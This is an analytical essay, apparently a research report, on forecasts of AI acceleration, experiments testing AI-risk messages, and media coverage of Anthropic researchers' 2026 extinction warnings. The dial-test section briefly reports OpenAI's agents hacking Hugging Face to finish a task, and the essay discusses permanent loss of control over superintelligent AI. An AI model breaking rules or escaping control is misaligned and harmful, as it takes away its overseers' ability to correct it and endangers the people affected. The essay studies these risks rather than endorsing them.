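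Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* why doubling the speed of AI progress requires researchers' work to speed up by much more than two times. Better AI comes from more computing power and better methods, and researchers influence only the methods. If computing power keeps growing as before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the overall speed. Finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where these matter equally, the speed-up in researchers' work has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Because good ideas also get harder to find, Cotra's rough estimate is ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about 12. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and hadn't seen the unredacted version.

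Readers can't check the most important step, because it rests on evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Cotra says the redactions include METR's reasons for thinking that AI is now responsible for most of the acceleration. The report is also missing the evidence that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change. The public therefore can't see the reasons for the 80% figure, which METR itself calls a guess.

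The forecasters also extended several trends, including how much of Anthropic's research AI does and how much faster its staff say they work, and got dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these trends come from the same company, and some rely on staff estimates of their own productivity. The dates could therefore all be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent.

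### From running late to running ahead

The February and November figures measure different things, so they don't show that the story was right all along. In February, events were moving at 65% of the predicted speed, averaged across many predictions about money, computing power and test scores. By November, reality was five months ahead of the story, but that figure covers only how much AI speeds up AI progress, which had been one of the story's worst predictions in February. Either AI's contribution grew very quickly during 2026, or the surveys and estimates behind the February figure had missed some of it, or METR's figure is too high.

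The change also doesn't vindicate the 2025 model. The physicist objected that the data couldn't support its curve, and that would remain true even if a superhuman coder arrived next year. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's newer model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more in November. Unless METR's estimate is wrong, that probability was far too low, and Lifland and colleagues say they haven't reached strong conclusions about why.

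Kokotajlo's median forecast for the Automated Coder moved by about two years within eight months, mostly because of new evidence about a technology he follows full-time. Forecasters should change their minds when they get new evidence, and this group publishes its reasons each time. Still, anyone who uses the latest date should expect it to move again, perhaps by as much, and in a direction nobody can predict.

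The grades and updates cover how fast AI improves, not how the scenario ends. There may now be less time to find out whether a superintelligent AI would try to kill people and whether a company would pause in time, but both questions are as uncertain as they were in April 2025.

Some of the old problems recurred when the November reports reached the public. The summary line of the Chinese article said that the predicted date had moved up by five months. The body correctly explained that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the *story*, while the forecast itself had moved much further. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, began by saying that Anthropic was developing its AI around twice as quickly as a year earlier, and only later added that METR's estimate was about "well specified" tasks.

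*‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) states in its headline that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". This is a fair summary of a forecast in which 2027 is likely for one milestone and about as likely as not for a more advanced one. But "as soon as" gives only the early end of the range, and readers tend to remember the year.

### Testing policies against stories

The AI Futures Project has also proposed using scenarios to test policies, which doesn't require the scenarios to come true. In this method, which it calls *scenario scrutiny*, people who propose a policy write a concrete story about how it would work and look for the point where it fails.

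In a short policy brief, a writer can propose in one sentence that the United States and China pause the development of more powerful AI. To turn that proposal into a story, the writer has to decide who inspects the data centres, what the inspectors do when a company refuses to let them in, and how the American president reacts to a rumour that China is cheating. If the writer can't find a believable answer, the proposal has a gap that the single sentence hid.

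One check is whether everyone in the story has a reason to act as the plan requires. The group considers it a flaw, though not a fatal one, if a plan works only when a major government or company acts against its own interests. A reader objected that political leaders often act on whim or ego, so reasoning about national interests can mislead. The group answered that a plan may rely on irrational behaviour if its author can explain why to expect it. Another commenter noted that any such story makes unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide and who will obey without being forced. A story in which someone orders a pause during a race between companies does not test the plan if nobody has the power to give that order.

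The conjunction problem matters less here, because a story with a 1% chance of coming true can still reveal a gap, such as a treaty without inspectors, that would cause trouble in many other futures. But succeeding in one story is weak evidence for a policy, because the writer can choose a story that suits it. A pause that works when one company is far ahead might fail when four are level. Testing each policy against several stories, including some written by its opponents, would make it harder to pick only favorable ones. For this kind of testing, a detailed story like *AI 2027* works best alongside a set of scenarios like the one in the International AI Safety Report, because the detail exposes gaps in a policy and the set provides different futures to test it in.

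### A year or a range of years

The philosopher Toby Ord, who co-wrote *Probing the Improbable*, has argued that people who forecast powerful AI should give the public a broad range of dates. The August 2026 forecasts by Lifland and colleagues show why. Each forecaster gave dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of an Automated Coder, assuming that AI advances as fast as technically feasible.

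| | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Lifland's 10% date is less than three years before his median, while his 90% date is more than 40 years after it. Someone who heard only "2030" would miss both the chance that it happens within a year and the chance that it takes more than 40 years. A government that plans for a single year may fail to prepare for either. Governments need emergency plans now in case it happens within a year, but because it could take decades, it is also worth funding research and training people whose work will be useful only in the 2040s.

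Giving a range also protects the forecaster's credibility. If 2027 passes without the events in the scenario, many people will conclude that the authors were wrong, even though their original medians were consistent with that outcome. In a discussion on the group's blog, Kokotajlo wrote that the group had always said it didn't know when such AI would arrive. A reader replied that 2027 had still become his "claim to fame" and suggested putting an up-to-date forecast on the front page.

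It can be reasonable to emphasise an early date. If something dangerous has a 20% chance of happening within two years, people should hear about it, and a vivid story about 2027 will get more attention than a range that ends in 2070. But a warning can include both the early date and the full range. A newspaper has room for "There is about a one in ten chance by mid-2027, an even chance by 2030, and it could take until 2070", and that wording would have made the headlines of January 2026 much harder to get wrong.

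## Experiments on how people respond to AI risk messages

Headlines about *AI 2027* reached many people, but their reach doesn't show what readers went on to believe or do. Researchers can find out by showing people a message and questioning them afterwards. The strongest studies randomly assign people to see different messages or none. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so a clear difference between their answers probably comes from the messages. Studies that only question the same people before and after a message are weaker, because participants may guess what the researchers hope to hear or answer differently the second time for other reasons.

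The studies also measure different outcomes. A message can change what people believe about a risk, how much they worry about it, how close it feels to their own lives, which policies they support, or what they do. A message that convinces someone that extinction from AI is more likely may not lead them to sign a petition.

### Extinction headlines and present harms

Some critics think warnings about extinction draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how public debate handles risk, cites a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

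Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested part of this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three randomised experiments with a total of 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 participants from the United States, the second had 1,500 each from the United States and Britain, and the third had 4,800 from the United States. All came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

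One group saw five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, each with a few introductory lines. Another saw five about present harms, a third saw five about benefits, and a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they rated how capable AI is of causing each, how likely each is within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

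The extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. When participants in the third experiment rated the same thing on a ten-point scale, the 0.31-point rise was not statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction made sense because Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if no headline had any effect, about three or four of 69 tests would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

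Ratings of present harms mostly stayed the same or rose slightly, but in the second experiment the extinction headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points out of ten. This narrowly missed the corrected threshold for statistical significance. In the larger third experiment, the same rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, which fits poorly with a fall as large as 0.42 but leaves a small fall possible. Participants in the third experiment considered present harms more likely than existential ones, regardless of what they had read.

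These results can't show whether newspapers or legislators are distracted. Participants rated each harm on its own scale, so they could rate both highly. Newspapers have limited front-page space and committees have limited time, so attention to extinction leaves less for biased decisions. The critics were worried about this trade-off when the White House and Downing Street were discussing existential risk. Testing their claim would require counts of articles, hearings or research grants before and after prominent warnings. Participants also saw only five headlines in one sitting, which is much less exposure than years of news.

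In the University of Zurich press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes claims only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" reduce alertness to present ones. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, saying that the claim that long-term risks distract from present ones "simply is not true". The experiments support this stronger claim for individual readers' opinions shortly after they see a headline. The post also quotes Hoes's announcement of the study, in which she called the existential threat "sci-fi doom", so she was probably not trying to defend extinction warnings.

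### Making a distant risk feel close

People who have experienced extreme weather report stronger belief in climate change, but nobody has experienced a lasting loss of control over AI. A team at the University of Michigan built a program that might partly replace such experience. It asks people about their circumstances, writes the beginning of a story in which a policy problem affects them personally, and suggests the next few words whenever they pause while writing the rest. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes two randomised experiments with the program. Neither was about AI risk, and AI was only the writing tool.

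The first experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding. One group spent about six minutes writing a story in which they had to wait 14 months for a medical specialist because the government had paid for less training. Another group read a story about a girl whose cancer was cured by a new therapy. A third group used the program to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The second experiment, with 894 people, had the same design but was about a cyberattack on satellites, and its reading group read a scenario from a NATO workshop.

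The table shows how much higher the group that wrote about the risk scored than each of the others, in standard deviations.

| Topic and comparison group | Felt closeness | Policy support |
|---|---|---|
| Science funding, readers | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Science funding, unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.10 (not significant) |
| Satellites, readers | 0.38 | 0.54 |
| Satellites, unrelated writing | 0.90 | 0.67 |

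If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.36 means that a randomly chosen writer would feel closer to the risk than a randomly chosen reader about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. That is a noticeable difference for six minutes of writing, though the two groups' answers still overlap a lot.

In the first experiment, the writers imagined a harm from funding cuts while the readers learned about a cure, so the difference in closeness could come from the subject of the story instead of from writing about oneself. In the second experiment, both groups dealt with a satellite attack and the result was almost the same, so the subject is a less likely explanation.

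Policy support followed a different pattern from closeness, rising substantially for satellites and hardly at all for science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues had expected a larger effect for satellites because the subject divides people less, but they had also switched to a more detailed measure of policy support, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Familiarity seems to matter too. Among people who knew little about science funding, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations compared with readers, but it barely changed among the rest. Many people know little about how AI might cause a catastrophe, so a personal story about one might change their views as much as the satellite story did, but nobody has used the program to test this.

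A similar idea had less effect on views about climate change. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) analysed the answers of 1,654 American parents, who had each read about two futures, one with little climate action and one with a lot. Some read a factual report. Others read AI-written letters from 2050, either from a stranger or from their own child, whose letters the AI based on the child's name, age and location.

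Both kinds of letter increased empathy for future generations. Neither increased support for a package of climate policies, and average support was slightly lower than with the report, by 0.01 and 0.05 points. Each parent also received 50 cents and could give it to a reforestation charity. The share who donated was three to four percentage points higher with the letters, a difference that could easily be chance, though the data are also compatible with a rise of nine or ten points. Letters from the parent's own child did no better than letters from a stranger. An exploratory analysis suggests that the letters made the good future seem less likely.

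As planned, the trial's researchers dropped everyone who had not opened both scenarios, which left 659 people in the report group but only 515 and 480 in the letter groups. If parents who disliked the letters were more likely to stop reading, the people who remained were no longer a fair comparison with the report group, even though the groups had been assigned at random.

The letters had less effect on policy support than the satellite stories, perhaps because the parents read a text instead of helping to write one, or because many of them probably already had settled opinions about climate policy. The second explanation fits the weak effect on people who were familiar with science funding. But the studies differ in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

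### Wording, arguments and counterarguments

Writers often describe AI systems as if they think, decide or want things, and critics worry that this language makes the systems seem more capable or threatening than they are. Hou, Hao and colleagues at New York University and Boston University tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They gave 718 Americans recruited through Prolific seven or eight pages to read about either large language models or recommendation systems. Half of the versions used humanlike language, and the rest gave the same facts without it.

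The wording made little difference. When the researchers combined the results for both technologies, the data favoured "no effect" for 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the belief that people might lose control of AI. Writers may still have good reasons to avoid humanlike language, such as accuracy, but this experiment gives no sign that reading it once frightens people.

Another 97 people read extracts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other serious harms, which Hou and colleagues called the "Doomsday" packet. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The strength of this evidence was measured with *Bayes factors*. The factor for safety testing was about 37, meaning that the observed answers were about 37 times as probable if views had changed as if they hadn't. The factor for the effect on society was about 147,000.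 The result was inconclusive for loss of control, the belief one would most expect such a packet to change.

The Doomsday result is weaker evidence than the result about wording, because it compares 97 people only with their own earlier answers. For safety testing and loss of control, the questions after the reading also differed from those before it, and everyone answered the two sets in the same order. If the later questions about safety testing tended to get more pessimistic answers, confidence would seem to fall even if nobody had changed their mind. The people who read the other packets answered the same two sets, so comparing the Doomsday group's change with theirs would have controlled for the difference in questions.

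An informal test suggests that counterarguments matter a great deal. Katja Grace, who led the 2023 survey of AI researchers, had written up a set of arguments for AI risk with Nathan Young and wanted to know whether the public would agree with the two of them about how strong each argument was. They polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one, and AI Impacts published the results on 4 September 2024 as *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (Grace and Young, 2024). Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI would be to cause human extinction or severe loss of power, read one argument, and then estimated it again.

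In the first round, each argument came with counterarguments, as in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024). One argument there is that people who gain much more power through AI may choose a future that others would find catastrophic. The counterarguments are that human values might turn out to be similar, and that the same worry applies to anything that gives people power. In this round, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 left them unchanged.

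In the main round, which included no counterarguments, 20% of participants (100 people) raised their estimates and 15% (75 people) lowered them. The average estimate rose about 1.3 percentage points from 24%. This small rise might be noise. If everyone who changed their estimate had been equally likely to raise or lower it, a split at least this uneven would happen about 7% of the time.

Grace and Young also included a control argument, which had the form of a warning but claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to producing music. Participants found it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments, but it was the third worst at raising estimates. How compelling people find an argument is therefore a poor guide to whether it changes their estimates, and perhaps to whether they have followed it. The argument from expert opinion was the worst at raising estimates. A commenter on the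 post suggested that, because it cited a 5% chance of extinction as an example, people who had started higher may have moved towards that number.

Grace and Young call their poll "small and scrappy", and they didn't check it carefully for errors. The counterargument result comes from only 40 people in a separate round, not from a random comparison. It still suggests that a rise in estimates doesn't prove good communication, because a one-sided text may produce a rise that a fuller text might remove.

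### Which warnings people choose

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey of 1,063 Americans conducted in October 2025 by a team from the Seismic Foundation, the agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. The team wrote 18 short messages about AI risk, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants picked the most and the least compelling of four messages. Because this method, *maximum difference scaling*, makes people choose between messages, they cannot give every message a high rating.

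Messages about jobs scored highest, and messages about children also did well. Weapons of mass destruction came in the middle, inequality and mental health did worse, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, but it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

The method ranks messages but can't measure how much effect each one has. If 3% of readers would sign a petition after reading about jobs and 2% after reading about extinction, extinction would rank lower even though it had persuaded many people. The ranking would be the same at 0.03% and 0.02%, though neither message would then have much effect. Trippenbach and colleagues call extinction messages "ineffective", but the survey shows only that people liked them less than the others.

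Three messages are also a small sample of what could be written about a theme. One mental-health message, about a chatbot therapist that made someone doubt what was real, lowered the average for its theme. Without it, people picked that theme as best about as often as worst. A better message about extinction might have improved that theme's result by a similar amount, though probably not enough to overtake jobs.

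The researchers are also campaigners who want public pressure for AI regulation, and in one part of their paper they ask, "Who do we reach out to that is easiest to convince?" They take extinction seriously themselves, so they had no obvious reason to want it ranked last. But the ranking supports their argument for using everyday worries to build support for regulation. Their focus groups complicate that strategy, because participants cared about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

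### News stories, a lecture and focus groups

In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that tries to raise awareness of existential risks, showed 350 Americans one of seven real news items about AI, either an article or a video, with 50 people per item. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. No group saw an unrelated item, so some of the rise may come from participants working out what the study was about.

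The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets have more effect, since Fox News items raised concern the least. But each outlet had a different story, and the story can matter a lot even within one outlet. Of two essays in Time, the one calling for AI development to be shut down raised the average extinction estimate by 11 points, the most of all seven items, while the other raised it by about 4, among the smallest increases.

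*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, in which the audience's median estimate of existential risk rose from 50% before the event to 70% after it. The event lasted about an hour. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin, and took questions from the audience.

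The rise in the median from 50% to 70% exaggerates the change. Participants chose among seven ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. The median therefore could not fall between 50% and 70%, and one person's answer moving above 60% can be enough to shift it from one to the other. The average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who completed both surveys, 29 chose a higher range the second time, 6 chose a lower one and 54 chose the same one.

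The survey had no control group, so it can't show how much of this the arguments caused. People who had just listened to Soares may have felt some pressure to give a higher answer, even anonymously. About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of those 129 have no matching second answer. If people who found the talk unconvincing were more likely to skip the second survey, the results would make the talk look more persuasive than it was. Soares also co-wrote the study. An organiser could deal with some of these problems by asking a random half of the audience to answer only before the event and the other half only after it.

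The change depended on how much people already knew. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Ten people are too few to support a conclusion about experts, but the pattern among those who had heard only a little resembles the larger effect that Ashkinaze and colleagues found in people who knew little about a topic.

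Focus groups offer the weakest evidence about the size of an effect. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious held two rounds of *dial tests*, in which people turn a dial to show their reaction as they listen to a script. The groups consisted of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) does not report the number of participants or any scores.

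The first-round script supported its warning of catastrophe by citing Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second script described how OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face that summer, which most participants hadn't heard about. Engagious reports that this story was much more persuasive and horrified many of them. However, the second script also dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, and added a claim that it is dehumanising and an admission that the risks sound like science fiction. Any of these changes, or the change of participants, could have contributed.

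If six of eight people in a focus group react strongly to a story, the true share in the population could be anywhere from about 35% to 97%, even if the group were a random sample. People in a group also influence one another. Focus groups are better for learning how people interpret a message and for finding ideas to test. Participants mentioned *Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* unprompted, and one woman asked who would regulate the regulators. A real incident plausibly persuades people more than warnings from chief executives do, and a randomised experiment could test this by changing only the paragraph that contains the incident or the warnings.

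### From belief to action

A change in one outcome is weak evidence of a change in another. The climate letters increased empathy but not policy support. In the science-funding experiment, felt closeness rose by more than twice as much as policy support. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that people who felt closer to a risk also tended to support action on it, and in their statistical model, closeness accounts for much of the effect on attitudes. But they controlled which story people got, not how close people felt, so something else, such as an existing interest in the subject, could have raised both closeness and support.

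People can also support a policy without believing in the danger that worries its advocates. In the first round of dial tests, participants favoured six measures, including mandatory incident reports and a way to switch off AI in a crisis, whether or not they worried about a future catastrophe. Someone may want companies to report incidents because they worry about privacy or harm to children. A campaign for such rules may therefore not need to convince anyone that AI could cause extinction, and support for the rules in a poll wouldn't mean that people expect extinction.

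Action is the hardest outcome to change, and these studies measure it least. The climate trial gave people real money to donate, but only 50 cents. Hoes and Gilardi included petition questions in their first experiment, but they base their conclusion about distraction on ratings. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people more likely to act, but didn't give them anything to sign. Nobody has shown that a warning about AI catastrophe makes people write to a representative or vote differently a month later.

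### Persuaded or better informed

Most of these studies measure only whether a message persuades people, moving them towards the sender's view. They don't measure whether it informs people, so that they understand the subject better even if they end up disagreeing with the sender. Since nobody knows the true probability of extinction from AI, researchers can't tell whether people's estimates become more or less accurate when they rise from 50% to 70%.

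The Harvard study treats greater confidence as a sign that people had updated their beliefs with more clarity. Average confidence rose from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale, and it rose most among newcomers. But a one-sided explanation can raise confidence, as a good one can. Specialists and superforecasters who have spent months on the question still disagree by a factor of ten or more, and a newcomer who learned this might reasonably become less confident.

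Some methods of persuasion work whether or not the message is accurate. Trippenbach and colleagues explain that people judge an event to be common when they can easily think of an example, so news about a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot may lead them to overestimate how common such deaths are. They recommend that campaigns use this tendency. The program that Ashkinaze and colleagues built can personalise any scenario, including one in their own demonstration in which gravity stops working. Making a risk feel close is useful if people underestimate it, but the same technique would also work for a risk they already overestimate.

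From the story about Hugging Face, participants learned of a real event that most of them had missed. The script then used the event to make threats to humanity plausible, though an agent that breaks rules to finish a task is only weak evidence for them. The dial tests measured whether participants accepted this inference, but not whether they understood how far it goes beyond the evidence.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), the methods supplement to a study of how to talk about AI and bias, describes the closest thing to a test of understanding. In a pilot survey, 250 people rated nine statements about AI, read one of five short definitions, and rated the statements again. Their understanding improved on average, and 21% said it had changed. Every participant read a definition, so there is no way to tell how much the answers would have shifted without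 one.

Some of the nine statements also have clearer right answers than others. The statement that "results from AI are always accurate" is false, but whether AI can develop a consciousness is disputed. One of the definitions told participants that AI lacks awareness "like humans do". Participants who then agreed less with the statement about consciousness may have accepted the definition without understanding AI any better. The FrameWorks Institute later ran randomised experiments with 7,867 people, including some who read no message, but these too were about bias and not catastrophe.

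Other studies asked about understanding but did not measure what people learned. Hou and colleagues gave participants a nine-question reading test and excluded anyone with fewer than seven correct answers. This ensured that the remaining people had followed the articles, but without a matching test beforehand, it could not show what they had learned. Grace and Young asked participants whether they understood the argument, which measures how people rate their own understanding.

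A study of AI warnings could measure what people learn by asking them questions that have correct answers. People who read that AI researchers see a 5% chance of extinction could be asked whether that figure is the median answer in a survey of opinions or the result of a calculation. People who read that a company "cannot rule out" that its model helps people make biological weapons could be asked whether the company has found that it does. Researchers could also ask people to explain the best argument against their own view, which both sides in the Forecasting Research Institute's eight-week project were able to do.

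## The September 2026 extinction warnings and the polls

Each message in these experiments reached a few thousand people at most. In September 2026, a post on the social network X by Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, drew more than 110 million views in a week. Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade".

### The resignation and the replies

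Coxon had spent about three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then for about four months at Anthropic. He resigned on Tuesday 8 September and accused both companies of acting irresponsibly. He wrote that OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake, and that Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they expected any rival to be less careful (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*).

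AI researchers had resigned with warnings before, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly agreed. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* reproduces their posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science team, wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at above 10% "within the next decade". He also wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligent AI and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that extinction or something similarly bad could happen in the next few years, and that more senior employees were generally more concerned.

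Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who was joining the board of OpenAI's foundation that week, also saw a meaningful risk. If people build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and then "most people could die".

The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports the objections to the warning. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, considered cyberattacks and disinformation serious risks but knew of no realistic scenario in which AI kills everyone. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called the warning a "doom loop" and said that the free market, industry cooperation and work with government could reduce the dangers. Michael was not a neutral judge, because the Pentagon was in a court dispute with Anthropic at the time over military use of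 its models.

In Congress, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The Democratic representative Lori Trahan pointed to a bill that would set up oversight of advanced models, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce one to pause development. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, wanted Anthropic to halt its planned share sale until someone had investigated Coxon's claims.

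### How the wording changed

Coxon's sentence was about what people believe is possible, so someone who puts the chance of extinction by 2030 at 1% could truthfully agree that AI "could" kill everyone by then. Hubinger wrote "we" when describing the possibility and "I personally" when giving the number. The ten-year period he gave ends in September 2036.

These differences soon disappeared. Axios opened its report by saying that three Anthropic researchers had warned that AI could destroy humans "this decade", but only Coxon had named that deadline. In the newsletter Not-Ship, Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly and a few lines later describes his estimate as the chance that AI "will destroy us by 2030". This shortens his ten years to about four. If the risk were the same every year and came to 10% over ten years, the risk by the end of 2030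 would be

1 − 0.9^0.43 ≈ 0.044,

or about 4%. Hubinger didn't say how he spreads the risk over time, so he may think the early years are more dangerous. But a reader can't get a figure for 2030 from what he wrote.

Some coverage also made Hubinger's estimate sound like a finding. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, writes that researchers had "publicly acknowledged" a non-zero chance of AI killing off humanity within a decade. "Acknowledged" implies an established fact, but Hubinger had reported a belief. The article's summary line refers to "Anthropic's warning", though Marks had said that he was writing in a personal capacity. The computer scientist Cal Newport went furthest, presenting a researcher's fear of an accident as a threat by the company in a blog post titled *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*.

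Coxon had generalised too, by writing about "the people building AI" as if they all agreed. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, serious concern about extinction was common but far from universal.

### A number heard in two ways

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* traces part of the alarm to a difference in how people use probabilities. A p(doom) of 10% can be "shorthand for enormous uncertainty about unprecedented technology" inside a laboratory, but people outside compare it with the risks of planes, drugs and nuclear reactors, where almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster. The article gives the hypothetical example of Boeing's head of safety telling passengers before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't yet know how to make it safe.

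People can reasonably hear 10% as a safety alarm. If Hubinger would bet at those odds, his uncertainty doesn't make the danger smaller. A passenger whose pilot has no idea whether the wings will hold has as much reason to get off as one whose pilot has measured a 10% failure rate.

An aircraft engineer's estimate would be more reliable than an AI researcher's because it would come from tests of parts and records of earlier flights. Two engineers would probably arrive at similar figures, but the same can't be said of two AI researchers. The comparison with Boeing also fails for the remedy, because grounding an aircraft removes the danger from that aircraft, whereas if one AI company stops, its rivals are still building.

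Researchers who use 10% to mean "I don't know, but I can't dismiss it" are also partly responsible for the confusion. In its guidance, the climate panel tells its authors not to express ignorance as a probability. Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence is arguably more useful to the public than his percentage, because the company could publish a plan and others could examine it.

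### Which event, and by when?

The coverage placed Hubinger's figure next to those of better-known people. The table gives the event and date for each figure, as Axios and Scribner report them.

| Person | Estimate | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI kills all humans | within ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | 10–20% | human extinction | none |
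| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none |
| Elon Musk | about 20% | "doom", not defined | none |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist | 99.99% | "doom", not defined | none |
| Yann LeCun, founder of AMI Labs | "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust" | "doom", not defined | none |

Only Hubinger's estimate specifies both a clear event and a date. Amodei's 25% looks more pessimistic than Hinton's 10–20%, but it is the chance of things going very badly, which could happen without human extinction, so Amodei may well think extinction less likely than Hinton does. LeCun gives no number, and his comparison with nuclear war means little to a reader who doesn't know how likely he thinks such a war is.

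Dates can matter even more than events. If a 10% risk per decade continued until 2100, the total would be

1 − 0.9^7.4 ≈ 0.54.

The risk would not necessarily stay constant, since people might solve the problem or the danger might come all at once. Still, Hubinger could be much more worried than Hinton, even though his figure looks lower. Nolan notes that the typical respondent in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers put the risk from losing control of AI at 10%, a figure "close to the one Hubinger cited". But Hubinger's figure covers ten years, while the survey's has no deadline.

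Yampolskiy's 99.99% leaves one chance in 10,000 for all the possible mistakes in his reasoning and all the ways people might avert the disaster combined. That is less room for error than the physicists at Brookhaven turned out to need.

Scribner also prints a chart of the Delphi panel's estimates, including 21.5% for dangerous AI capabilities, in an article about how AI could kill everyone. The panel's definition of catastrophe includes $100 billion in financial losses, so a reader who takes the figures as extinction estimates would badly misunderstand what those experts expect.

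Hinton warned against taking the figures too seriously, telling CNN in August that "anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess" and that such people are reporting a gut feeling. The next month he told the BBC that 10% was not an unreasonable estimate of the risk of extinction. The two views are consistent, because a gut feeling is a subjective probability like any other. Newspapers often print the number without the warning.

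### Guesswork, marketing and the duty to stop

Shendruk objects to the number itself, which she calls "a hunch with a percent sign". She argues that nobody has measured anything and that averaging many baseless numbers gives one baseless number. She is right that readers of a p(doom) have to trust the forecaster's reputation instead of a method. But Hubinger didn't claim a method when he said "I personally think", and a lack of data is no reason to put the risk near zero.

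A second criticism is that the warnings were advertising. Anthropic had filed confidentially in June for its share sale and hoped to list as early as mid-October, at a value that could approach $2 trillion. Investors who hear that a product might end the world may conclude that it is extremely powerful. Frightened governments might also write rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow.

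Coxon replied that he had left two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested and had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That is a good defense for him, but it doesn't apply to Hubinger and Marks, who stayed. Their posts would be unusual advertising, though, because a company about to sell shares doesn't usually want a senior employee to say that it has no plan for its central safety problem. Sacks cited the affair as a reason to stop the sale. Some observers thought Hubinger had simply blundered.

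Others defend the researchers as candid. Coxon wrote that executives choose moderate words for the press but express fear in private. Axios partly supports him, since its reporters had talked with dozens of insiders over several months and found them increasingly worried. If people in the companies are afraid, the public is better off knowing. But private conversations are hard to check, and Axios also calls the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise". The reporting is evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't establish whether the fear is justified.

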